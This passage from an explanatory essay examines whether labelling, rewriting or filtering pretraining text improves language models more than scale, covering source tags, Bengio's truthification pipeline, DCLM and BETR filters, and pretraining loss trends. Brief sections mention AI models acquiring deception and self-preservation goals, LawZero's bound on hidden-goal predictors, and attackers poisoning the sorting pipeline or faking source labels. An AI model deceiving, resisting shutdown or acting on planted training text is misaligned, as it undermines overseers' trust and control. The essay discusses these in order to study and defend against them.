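Labels that don't speed up learning can still be useful for control. When the researchers added a suitable topic and format to the test prompts, the average score of the model trained with those labels rose from 46.7 to 47.5. A developer can also amplify a label's influence. Let ℓ₀ be the scores the model gives the possible next tokens without the label, before converting them to probabilities, and ℓ₁ the scores with it. The amplified scores are

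ℓ = ℓ₀ + γ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

Setting γ to 1 gives the label its ordinary effect, and Fan and colleagues mostly used 1.5. Suppose only two words can come next, and each has a 50% probability without a label. If a "reference work" label raises one of them to 80% with γ = 1, it raises that word to about 89% with γ = 1.5. The extra confidence comes from the formula rather than from evidence, so this method is unsuitable where the probability itself matters, as in a medical forecast.

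### Learning which tags to trust

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn that a meaningless tag, such as a random string, marks useful text. They replaced the names of well-known people with made-up aliases and trained the model on tagged definitions saying who each alias was. Definitions with one tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, while definitions with another tag did not.

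The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions about them. Afterwards, it answered questions about a new alias better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The model had learned more from these definitions than from others of the same form because their tag had been reliable earlier in training. The effect appeared in both pretrained models and models trained from scratch, and tended to be stronger in larger ones.

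This result addresses the argument about web text more directly than a gain in benchmark averages would, because it shows that a label can change how much a model learns. It resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that adding a special token to useful biographies recovered much of the knowledge lost to filler.

In both cases, however, the model learns that a tag predicts usefulness, which is different from truth. A fan site about a fictional world may agree closely with hundreds of other pages about that world, so a model that judged sources by agreement would learn to trust it. That trust would be justified for questions about the fictional world, but the tag would protect the model's picture of the real world only if the model also learned where the site's claims apply.

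In the experiments described earlier, naming a fiction author reduced a model's belief in false documents, but crediting famous institutions made no difference. A tag may work better than a single phrase at the start of a document if the model can learn how reliable the tag is from thousands of examples during training. Text could also be labelled with quality scores from another model. Gao and colleagues cite work by Korbak and colleagues (2023), who put such scores in front of pretraining text. Asking for a high score later produced output that people preferred, though what people prefer is not always true.

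### Separating claims from facts

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed labelling individual statements instead of documents. His talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) described a "truthification pipeline" that would rewrite all the text used to train current models so that every statement in the result is true. If someone wrote X and nobody can be sure of X, the training set would record that someone wrote X. It would state that X is true only if X is certain.

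Bengio's aim is safety. A model that imitates human writing may also pick up human goals, including deception and self-preservation, and Bengio wants a predictor with no goals of its own. But the method addresses the same mixture of fact and fiction as the argument about web text. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, give the sorting rules:

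| What the source contains | How the training set records it |
|---|---|
| A direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven statement | As a fact |
| A claim in a tweet, a news story or a scientific paper | As a communication act: who said it, where and when |
| A greeting, or a preference such as "Red is the best color" | As a communication act, because it is neither true nor false |

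In doubtful cases, the pipeline records a communication act, meaning that a source made a claim. One of the paper's examples is the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The training set would record the true statement that the society made this claim in 2025.

Recording claims this way doesn't establish which are true, so the design adds a component called the Explainer, which generates possible explanations for each statement in the training set. When a source makes a claim, one of these explanations must be that the claim is true. The model then estimates the probability of each explanation, including possible motives for saying something false.

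A calculation shows how this could handle fiction. Suppose the chance that a certain bridge collapsed last year is 1 in 1,000, and a newspaper is 1,000 times as likely to report a collapse when one has happened as when none has. Its report raises the probability to about 50%. An independent report from an equally reliable newspaper raises it to 99.9%, but a second newspaper that copied the first adds no further evidence. A novelist is about as likely to invent a collapse whether or not one occurred, so a novel describing one leaves the probability at 0.1%. The model can still learn from the novel how people talk during a disaster.

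Once trained, the model could either predict what someone would say about the bridge or give its own estimate of whether the bridge collapsed, depending on how the question was put. Ordinary pretraining has no separate form for these two questions, which is one reason it is hard to tell whether a chatbot's false answer is its own estimate or a prediction of what a person would write.

### What the LawZero paper proves

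The main theorem concerns safety. The researchers group all possible predictors by how far they are from the ideal one. They call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit, even with a guardrail that blocks answers it judges too risky. They then prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* limits how much training can increase that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

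The proof is short because the difficult part is in the assumptions. The researchers argue that *R* should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* should be small because training never rewards the model for the effects of its answers. They acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate either number in practice. The theorem measures harm using the ideal predictor's estimates, given the training data, so the bound can hold while a danger remains if the data are misleading about it.

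The argument for accuracy is more closely related to data quality. Bengio and colleagues call a model cautious if it is rarely much more confident than the ideal predictor. For example, it should rarely give a statement a probability above 95% when the ideal predictor would give it one below 90%. They prove that such cases become vanishingly rare with enough training, but this follows almost immediately from their assumption that the model's answers approach the ideal predictor's on nearly all questions.

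Two further assumptions matter more for fiction. One is that the best explanations of what people write will usually involve facts about the world, because one fact can explain many separate claims. The other is that "X is true" will keep its ordinary meaning in subjects where the model has seen almost no facts that are certain. The researchers say experiments need to check both assumptions.

Krestnikov's experiments with coherent falsehoods show why the first needs checking. If thousands of sources repeat the same wrong rule, a simple way to explain all their claims is that the rule is true. A better explanation might be that the sources copied one another, but the model has to discover that. The rewritten text would help by keeping authors and dates, which many web corpora discard, but the model could still reach the wrong conclusion.

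### What LawZero has built, and the objections

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the rewriting system but give no finished algorithm and report no experiments. They recommend training the predictor from scratch, but suggest that a trial with an existing language model could provide useful evidence. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction.

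The safety case in LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated unintended mistakes or the larger systems that people might build around the predictor.

Critics doubt the design would work as well in practice as in theory. They also argue that LawZero's system may arrive too late to matter, because the leading companies' models are improving so fast and are so expensive to match.

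At the 2025 talk, an audience member objected that an attacker who knew about the pipeline could plant text designed to fool it. Bengio replied that the pipeline would treat uncertain web text as claims, so a planted falsehood would enter the training set only as a claim found on a website. This is a good defence against a single false page, but a weaker one against an attacker who plants the same claim on many apparently unrelated sites or corrupts the sorting system itself. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the sorting system remains open to attack.

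Bengio said the hardest part might be the meaning of the statements, because a model might learn to use "X is true" for something slightly different, such as "most careful writers would say X". He had arguments against this but couldn't rule it out, and suggested tests that compare how the model and an ordinary language model use such statements.

The sorting rules are also unclear. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a fact, but people accept that statement because it explains many measurements, not because it is itself a direct measurement, a computation or a mathematical proof. If well-supported theories count as facts, someone has to decide which ones qualify, but if they don't, the training data will contain very few certain facts about history, medicine or everyday life.

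Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the proposal requires a different training objective as well as different data processing. So if LawZero's system turned out to have an excellent world model, that alone wouldn't show that relabelled text was the reason.

### Labelling three documents

Suppose a corpus contains an invented novel called *The Ninth Arch*, in which a bridge in Leeds collapses, an encyclopedia article about the novel, and a news report about a real bridge. A developer could label them like this:

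| | Novel | Encyclopedia article | News report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Author, publisher, year | Site and date of revision | Newspaper and date |
| Genre | Novel | Reference article about a novel | News |
| What the writer asserts | Nothing about real events | What happens in the novel, and facts about its author and publication | What happened, and what officials said |
| Sample sentence | "The bridge fell at dawn." | "The bridge collapses in chapter nine." | "The council closed the bridge on Monday." |
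| Sentence rewritten as a claim | In *The Ninth Arch*, the bridge falls at dawn. | The encyclopedia states that the bridge collapses in chapter nine of *The Ninth Arch*. | The newspaper reported that the council had closed the bridge on Monday. |

The first two rows can go in front of the text as a label, which the model reads but doesn't have to predict. The developer should leave the label off about a tenth of the documents, and repeat it in each training sequence when a document spans several. A novel of 120,000 tokens fills 30 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so a label only at the start would leave 29 unmarked. The label should include the title or site as well as the genre, because broad categories have had little effect in experiments so far. The developer can add the label of a reference work when the finished model answers factual questions, and leave it off when a user asks for a story.

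The scheme has no column for "true" or "false". If the newspaper got the day wrong, a "true" label would be wrong too, but the newspaper's name and date would still be correct. A source label can still mislead, as "preprint" would have for the fake studies of bixonimania, but it may let the model learn how often that kind of source is wrong.

The most likely failure is a missing label. Someone may paste the collapse scene into a forum without naming the book, and the corpus would record it as a forum post. A classifier could flag such excerpts. Its false alarms would do less damage than a filter's, because the text stays in the corpus. However, the model may learn less from a real report labelled as a novel.

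The encyclopedia article about the novel is the hardest to label, because it mixes facts about the world, such as the author's date of birth, with events in the plot, such as the collapse. One label for the whole article can't separate them. Rewriting each sentence can, but the rewriting model has to recognise which sentences describe the plot, and plot summaries usually state events in the present tense without repeating "in the novel". If the model misses one, it may turn a correct summary into a report of a real disaster.

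The novel may also contain facts, such as that the River Aire runs through Leeds. A model that learned to ignore everything labelled "novel" would lose these facts, along with what the book teaches about how people behave. Training with an ordinary label lets the model learn which statements hold across genres. A strict rewriting system would have to decide whether the author was asserting the fact about the river or setting a scene.

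If labels are ordinary text, anyone can also fake one by publishing a page that begins with an encyclopedia's name. The developer should therefore wrap real labels in reserved markers and strip those markers from web pages and users' prompts.

To check whether the scheme worked, the developer could adapt the previous section's test with planted claims. They would ask the trained model whether the bridge in the novel really collapsed, once with the novel's label, once with a newspaper's label and once without a label. If the answer is yes even with the newspaper's label, the labels have failed to keep the invented event separate. If the answer is yes without a label but no with the newspaper's label, the model has learned the difference but doesn't apply it by default.

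## Cleaner text compared with more scale

In its stronger form, the argument about web text is that cleaner text improves a model more than the same money spent on scale. Testing this requires expressing the benefit of cleaner text as an equivalent increase in scale. If a model trained on cleaner text matches one that used four times as much computation on ordinary text, the cleaner text has a compute multiplier of 4. By the square-root rule, that is equivalent to about twice as many parameters and twice as many training tokens.

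### Truthfulness and model size

The benchmark *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) seemed to show that scale made models worse. It has 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size.

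Lin and colleagues attributed the false answers to imitation of web text. If web pages often repeat a false answer, a model that imitates them well will give that answer a high probability, and larger models imitate better. They expected fine-tuning toward a goal other than imitating web text to improve truthfulness more than scale would. They had dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly, which exaggerated how much truthfulness fell with size in GPT-3, but it also fell with size in other model families.

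*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) compared two models trained with about the same amount of computation on text from the same collection. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Although its text was no cleaner, Chinchilla scored 43.6% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without worked examples, compared with 29.5% for Gopher.

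OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at this test after pretraining, but improved greatly after training on human feedback. The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest because its questions and answers have circulated on the web for years, and newer models may have memorised them.

### From a web crawl to a filtered corpus

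DataComp-LM, which an academic and industry group released in 2024, lets researchers compare filters on the same raw text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran its filters on a random sample and measured how much text survived. The main pipeline works like this:

1. A program extracts the text from every page that Common Crawl collected before 2023, which gives 240 trillion tokens.
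2. Simple rules discard most of it. One keeps only English, which on its own leaves 28% of the tokens. Another removes pages that repeat themselves and leaves 45%. A third requires at least two occurrences of common words such as "the" and "with", which gets rid of menus and lists, and leaves 50%. Together with several similar rules, they leave 13%.
3. Another program removes duplicate documents.
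4. A small classifier scores the remaining documents by their wording, and the pipeline keeps the highest scores. That leaves 2.1% of the original sample.

The full-size dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has about 3.8 trillion tokens. The last step uses a classifier trained to distinguish examples of good text from ordinary web pages, so the result depends on which examples were chosen. They came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by AI models.

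FineWeb-Edu, also from 2024, instead selects pages for their educational value. Its developers had a language model rate sample pages from 0 to 5, trained a classifier to imitate the ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 3. In their tests, models trained on the filtered pages scored 37% on the academic test MMLU, compared with 33% for the unfiltered version, and 57% on the science test ARC, compared with 46%.

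Rewriting documents keeps more of the text than filtering them out. Documents in Nemotron-CC, another corpus based on Common Crawl, were sorted into quality tiers, and a language model rephrased some of them. It rephrased documents in the lowest tier once and those in the highest tier in five styles, producing 1.9 trillion of the corpus's 6.3 trillion tokens. Rewriting can recover information from a badly written page, but it's risky for fiction. If a model turns a pasted chapter of a novel into clear expository prose, it removes the dialogue and narrative style that would have let another model recognise the events as invented.

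### Gains at the same budget

A team at Apple made the most detailed comparison of these corpora in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), training over 500 models. They also introduced BETR, a filter that selects web pages resembling benchmark questions. BETR converts the questions and 10 million sample documents into vectors that represent their meaning, then ranks the documents by similarity to each question. A document's score depends on its best rank for any question. A small classifier then predicts scores for the rest of the corpus.

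The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters, all trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. TriviaQA and WebQuestions test factual knowledge, and the average covers ten benchmarks.

| Training text | MMLU | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl after rules only | 54.6 | 43.8 | 25.6 | 63.3 |
| The same, with the DCLM classifier | 63.1 | 43.4 | 24.4 | 64.8 |
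| The same, with BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks | 62.6 | 47.9 | 26.0 | 66.5 |
| Nemotron-CC, no further filter | 60.8 | 45.3 | 27.6 | 64.9 |
| Nemotron-CC with the DCLM classifier | 67.3 | 44.2 | 27.5 | 65.9 |
| Nemotron-CC with BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks | 68.7 | 49.2 | 26.9 | 66.6 |
| Nemotron-CC with BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks | 68.3 | 50.2 | 25.5 | 67.5 |

The DCLM classifier raised the MMLU score by 8.5 points but didn't improve scores on TriviaQA or WebQuestions, so a model can do much better on exam questions without recalling more facts. Nemotron-CC beat the other corpus on most tests, but its developers also removed duplicates differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. The Apple team didn't remove test questions from Nemotron-CC because their method can't find questions that a model has rephrased.

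Matching BETR took 4.7 times as much compute with no further filtering of the text, and 1.8 times as much with the DCLM classifier. The first figure is equivalent to about 2.2 times as many parameters and 2.2 times as many tokens. The compute multiplier varied greatly between tasks. On Nemotron-CC, it was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, a test of elementary science, 5.2 for MMLU, 2.8 for WebQuestions and 1.8 for Winogrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. Selection seems to help most when the useful information is concentrated in certain documents.

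BETR's advantage comes partly from choosing training text to suit the benchmarks used to score it. On 39 other benchmarks, the version aimed at the original ten scored 44.2, below the DCLM classifier's 46.3.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated the rate over a longer period. They took one public training corpus and one public recipe for building and training a model from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models using combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per model, six years of data improvements had a compute multiplier of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for improvements in model recipes. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent.

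The result probably reflects the content of the newer corpora rather than their extra size. A model trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter would need about 6 billion tokens at this budget, and the 2019 corpus, which contained web pages linked from Reddit, had about 9 billion. But "better data" here covers everything that changed between the corpora, including text extraction, newer pages and filters. Nobody has measured how much of the result came from removing false or fictional text.

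These figures support the view that data can matter more than scale for a small model with a fixed budget, but they come from models that cost thousands of times less to train than the largest ones. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have spare capacity, and that many improvements to model design were valuable because they made larger training runs possible.

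*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check using text with well-documented sources. It describes a corpus of eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, parliamentary debates, code and old books. Only a small part comes from general web pages. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on text from the corpus performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size that had trained with similar computation. If the web's mixture of fact and fiction severely limited models, one might have expected the new models to perform better. However, the comparison is loose because the Common Pile includes old novels and forum discussions, and licensing rules exclude much good factual text.

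### What the filters select

No step in the DCLM pipeline checks whether a statement is true. A clear explanation of an ineffective treatment could score higher than a clumsy explanation of an effective one. Educational-value scores have the same limitation, since a page can teach an outdated theory well.

The Apple team's experiments suggest that factual style isn't what makes these filters work either. They used the BETR method to select web text resembling several kinds of source, then trained 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens of each selection:

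| Kind of text the filter looked for | Average on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No further filter | 56.0 |
| Code from GitHub | 52.3 |
| English Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| Simple explanations and AI-written answers, as in DCLM | 60.2 |
| Generated mathematics problems | 60.4 |
| Questions from 39 other benchmarks | 60.9 |

Training on pages that resembled Wikipedia worked no better than training on unselected pages. Training on text that resembled explanations and worked problems worked much better, probably because most benchmarks test question answering. A page can resemble Wikipedia without being accurate, so the Wikipedia result doesn't show that accuracy is useless. But an increase in benchmark scores after filtering doesn't show that the filter removed falsehoods.

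The filters also select different documents. The DCLM classifier and the version of BETR aimed at 39 benchmarks had only 32% agreement in the top tenth of documents they selected, but the resulting models performed almost equally well. The filters therefore don't appear to be finding a single common core of good text.

Filtering web text for educational value may also remove fiction. A short story about a divorce has little obvious educational value, so a strict filter would probably reject it, along with what a model could learn from it about motives and conversation. Not every filter has this effect. Wettig and colleagues found that a popular one nearly tripled the share of creative writing. Exam-style benchmarks are unlikely to show what a model loses when stories are removed, so developers should measure the share of each genre before and after filtering, even if they don't intend to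 affect fiction.

### A strict filter and a loose one at two budgets

Cleaning also reduces the amount of text. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that how strictly to filter data for models trained on images and captions depends on the computation available. Strict filtering works well when computation is limited, because training ends before the best examples run out. More computation means repeating those examples, and the model learns less from each repetition, so new examples of lower quality become more valuable.

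The Apple team found a similar trend for language models, even when they never repeated any text. They trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of Nemotron-CC, and fitted the best percentage to keep, *F*, to the number of arithmetic operations in training, *C*:

*F* = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25

Under this formula, a budget 10,000 times as large calls for keeping ten times as much text. Consider two developers who both train on 20 tokens per parameter:

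| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 10²⁰ | 10²³ |
| Parameters | 0.9 billion | 29 billion |
| Training tokens needed | 18 billion | 577 billion |
| Best of the four percentages tested | 3% | 30% |
| Percentage given by the formula | 4% | 22% |
| Passes through the strictest 3% (189 billion tokens) | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Passes through the top 30% (1.9 trillion tokens) | 0.01 | 0.3 |

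The first developer will use only a tenth of the strictest selection, so it has no reason to accept lower-quality text. The second would have to train on that selection three times. Three passes do little harm by themselves, but a larger model also gains more from varied text. The large-budget column is an extrapolation, since the formula was fitted to models with budgets of up to about 6 × 10²¹.

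Developers who sell access to their models usually train them for much longer than this, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. At 15 trillion tokens, a developer would go through the 3% kept by the strictest filter about 79 times, the top 30% about 8 times and the whole corpus 2.4 times. But the Apple team found that when they kept model size fixed and only trained for longer, the best filter became less strict much more slowly.

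*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports similar experiments with quality classifiers but finds no clear relation between the budget and the best percentage after accounting for noise. The paper tentatively attributes the difference to the Apple team's reliance on extrapolation.

Studies agree more about repetition. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that better text gives a lower loss when all the text is repeated equally often. When the best text is scarce, though, loosening the filter to include more text works better than repeating the best text. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), larger models overfit faster on repeated data, meaning that they memorise it and get worse at predicting new text. Past a certain point, more repetition does harm. Strong weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters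 toward zero during training, reduced this overfitting by about 70%. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also describes evidence that such methods delay overfitting, so a developer with a small clean corpus can get more out of it than the early studies suggested.

### Training without a filter

Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case of no filtering, using random samples of the raw crawl. For comparison, they applied five filters to copies of the smallest sample. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each raw sample and each filtered copy until more training stopped helping or their budget ran out. They then measured how well the models predicted three other collections of text, including FineWeb-Edu.

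For a model with 15 million parameters, the raw crawl looked unlikely ever to beat four of the five filters. For models with at least 330 million, it eventually beat all five, including the full DCLM pipeline, and larger models reached that point sooner. With enough training, these models predicted educational text better after learning from the whole crawl than from the cleanest 2% of it.

The sample had only 670 million tokens, so training repeated the filtered versions many times. The researchers then used samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. They compared the raw crawl only with text filtered by the full set of simple rules, which keeps 13% of the text. As the sample grew, the raw crawl needed more passes to outperform the filtered text. With a model of 1 billion parameters, it needed about one pass for 670 million tokens, three for 2 billion and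 ten for 10 billion.

They extend this trend to the full 240 trillion tokens, a corpus 24,000 times as large as the biggest sample, and estimate that the raw crawl would outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs and ten times a forecast for 2030. So even if the estimate is right, filtering is worthwhile for every developer today.

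The Apple team's formula reaches 100% much earlier, at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The two estimates are compatible because "no filter" means different things in the two studies. Nemotron-CC had already been filtered by the rules that remove most of the crawl, so the formula concerns whether to filter it further. The team also acknowledges that the formula may fail near 100%. Together, the estimates suggest that the largest developers may have little use for strict quality scores but should still remove obvious rubbish.

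Mohri and colleagues also added two kinds of junk text, random strings of letters and web pages with their words shuffled. Both harmed the smallest model. But at 330 million parameters, a model trained on the crawl plus up to several times as much shuffled text eventually did better than one trained on the crawl alone. Shuffled pages still show which words appear together, such as "France" and "Paris". The result fits the earlier experiments with random biographies, in which longer training recovered much of the knowledge lost to filler.

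The model trained with shuffled pages still lost its advantage at the first token of a document, because there was no earlier text to show what kind of document it was. Mohri and colleagues don't expect larger models to fix this. By the same reasoning, labels for fiction can help where the context doesn't show whether a text is fiction, and scale can't help there. A short question to a chatbot also provides little context, much like the start of a document.

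False text is a different matter. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if enough pages called it Copenhagen, however large the model was. To see how common such errors are, they searched the crawl for documents about MMLU questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer:

| Subject | Supporting documents per question | Contradicting documents per question |
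|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

In the last three subjects, between 6% and 8% of the documents that took a side were wrong. A model that copied those proportions would still strongly favour the correct answer. That is reassuring about academic facts, but the researchers chose subjects with rare keywords, where misinformation is probably rare too. They didn't look at subjects that fiction routinely gets wrong, such as the effects of a blow to the head, where the proportion of wrong documents could be much higher.

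### Keeping bad examples

Some text may be useful for training because it is bad. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on ordinary web text mixed with varying amounts of toxic text from the message board 4chan. Models trained on more toxic text represented toxicity more distinctly from other features. They also produced more toxic output at first, but this output was easier to suppress afterwards without much harm to their other abilities.

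This resembles the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, in which a direction for truth didn't appear if every training example was true. A developer who removes every conspiracy theory from a corpus might get a model that repeats fewer of them but is worse at recognising them. By analogy, some clearly marked fiction could help a model learn what fiction is. The toxicity experiments don't test this, and toxic language is easier to recognise from its wording than a false claim in a sober report. Their results also depend on later training to suppress the unwanted behaviour, so they are of little use to someone who plans to use a pretrained model as it is.

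### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Most of this evidence comes from small models, because leading companies rarely publish pretraining results. OpenAI made an exception in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026) published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that progress in AI depends mainly on training better predictors of text. The loss was measured right after pretraining, on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code that was kept out of the training data.

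According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A model typically gives the correct token a probability of 37% at a loss of 0.99 and 47% at a loss of 0.76.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

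A sudden fall like this could come from better data, more computation or better training methods, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed. Both OpenAI's chart and METR's fit plot the loss against time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see it plotted against training computation. That plot would show how much of the fall could be explained by scale. Even then, separating the effect of data from that of training methods would require training models on old and new corpora with the same methods, as Patel and Han did on a small scale.

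In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require a sudden change in data quality. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used the computing power it had accumulated to train larger models in quick succession. gw presents this as the default explanation for others to beat, not as an established fact. The explanation combines scale with methods, and better data could be part of the research.

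The choice of test text also limits what the record can show about fiction. A company could lower its models' loss on code by training them on more code, and Raschka mentions the amount of code as an example of what developers adjust. The loss could therefore have fallen even if the models became no better at distinguishing a thriller from a medical report.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz worries that the chart may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which could hide real progress. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the whole pattern might be an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

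Pretraining isn't the only way to improve a model. Pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the finished models improved enormously. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but overall capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and also noted that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A company can therefore improve a model's answers by spending on reinforcement learning as well as on cleaner text or more scale.

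### Not knowing and guessing

A chatbot may give a false answer because it learned something false in pretraining or, perhaps more often, because it learned nothing reliable and guessed. Cleaner text could help with the first problem but not necessarily the second.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, each in ten wordings. They tested each fact in two ways, for example by asking a model to name the cure for an invented disease and by asking it whether a proposed cure was right. The models consistently learned to recognise correct answers before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answers before the ability to recognise them. The training loss did not reveal this gap, which is another reason not to treat loss as a measure of factual knowledge.

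The researchers then tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models on real data from 2002 to 2024: closing levels of the S&P 500 index, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. For poorly covered events, the models could neither produce nor recognise the right number. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with still more they could produce it. They reached this last stage earliest for the S&P 500 and never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

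Language models have trouble recalling the winning lottery numbers for a particular week because the web doesn't repeat them often enough. Fiction isn't the cause, since few novels include those numbers. A strict filter could make recall worse, because a rule that requires common words would discard a page of numbers. More parameters would help to some extent, as the tests of obscure facts in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* showed.

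Davidson and colleagues also changed some facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer when asked an open question but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. The new text did not state that the old answer was wrong. Adding correct pages to a corpus may therefore change a model's answers without making it reject the error, which is an argument for including text that explicitly corrects mistakes.

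To measure guessing, a test must let a model decline to answer and count those cases separately from wrong answers. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) did this with short factual questions. Two small models from that year, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, answered 8.6% and 8.1% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o mini declined to answer 0.9% and got 90.5% wrong, while o1-mini declined 28.5% and got 63.4% wrong. The large difference in wrong answers came almost entirely from how often the models declined to answer, not from how many facts they could recall.

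A model that has learned more facts can even make more false statements, if it guesses more often. Suppose model A has learned the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses on 80% of the rest, while model B has learned 40 and guesses on 10% of the rest. If all the guesses are wrong, A makes 32 false statements and B makes 6. A developer who compared only these counts might conclude that B had learned from cleaner text.

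A fair comparison between cleaner text and a larger model would therefore report how many questions each model answers correctly, how many it declines, and how often it recognises the right answer when it can't produce it. If cleaning removes a false belief, the model should stop accepting the false answer even when someone suggests it. If it still accepts the false answer but declines more open questions, it is only guessing less often, and later training could probably have achieved that with less work.

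## Cleaner text compared with a different architecture or objective

A model trained on cleaner text or at greater scale is still usually a transformer that learns to predict the next token. Some critics think this combination of architecture and objective is the problem, and that no improvement in the text would give such a model a reliable picture of the world. If they are right, developers would need to change the architecture or objective, and separating novels from reference works in the training data would not solve the problem.

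The recipe consists of the network's architecture and its training objective, and developers can change each separately. A transformer could learn to predict the position on a chessboard instead of the next move, and a network with a quite different architecture could learn to predict the next word.

### The case against predicting text

The best-known critic, Yann LeCun, was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years before he left to found AMI Labs, which builds world models of the physical world. He raised a reported $1 billion for the company, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

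LeCun gave a full version of the argument in a conference keynote in September 2026. The Chinese site 雷峰网 published an edited translation as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. LeCun first compares the amount of data in text with the amount a child sees. The public text on the internet comes to about 30 trillion tokens, or 10¹⁴ bytes, and would take one person 400,000 years to read. A child's optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about one byte a second, so by the age of four the child has taken in as many bytes as all that text. (The published version gives the child 60,000 waking hours, which is more than the total number of hours in four years, but 14,000 would be enough to reach 10¹⁴ bytes.) LeCun concludes that text alone can't produce human-level intelligence, however well models score in mathematics and coding.

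A byte count doesn't measure how much useful information the data contains. Successive glimpses of a kitchen are nearly identical, while a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation into a few megabytes. The comparison is also an argument about coverage, because it suggests that cleaner text won't be enough but more varied data might be, even with the same objective.

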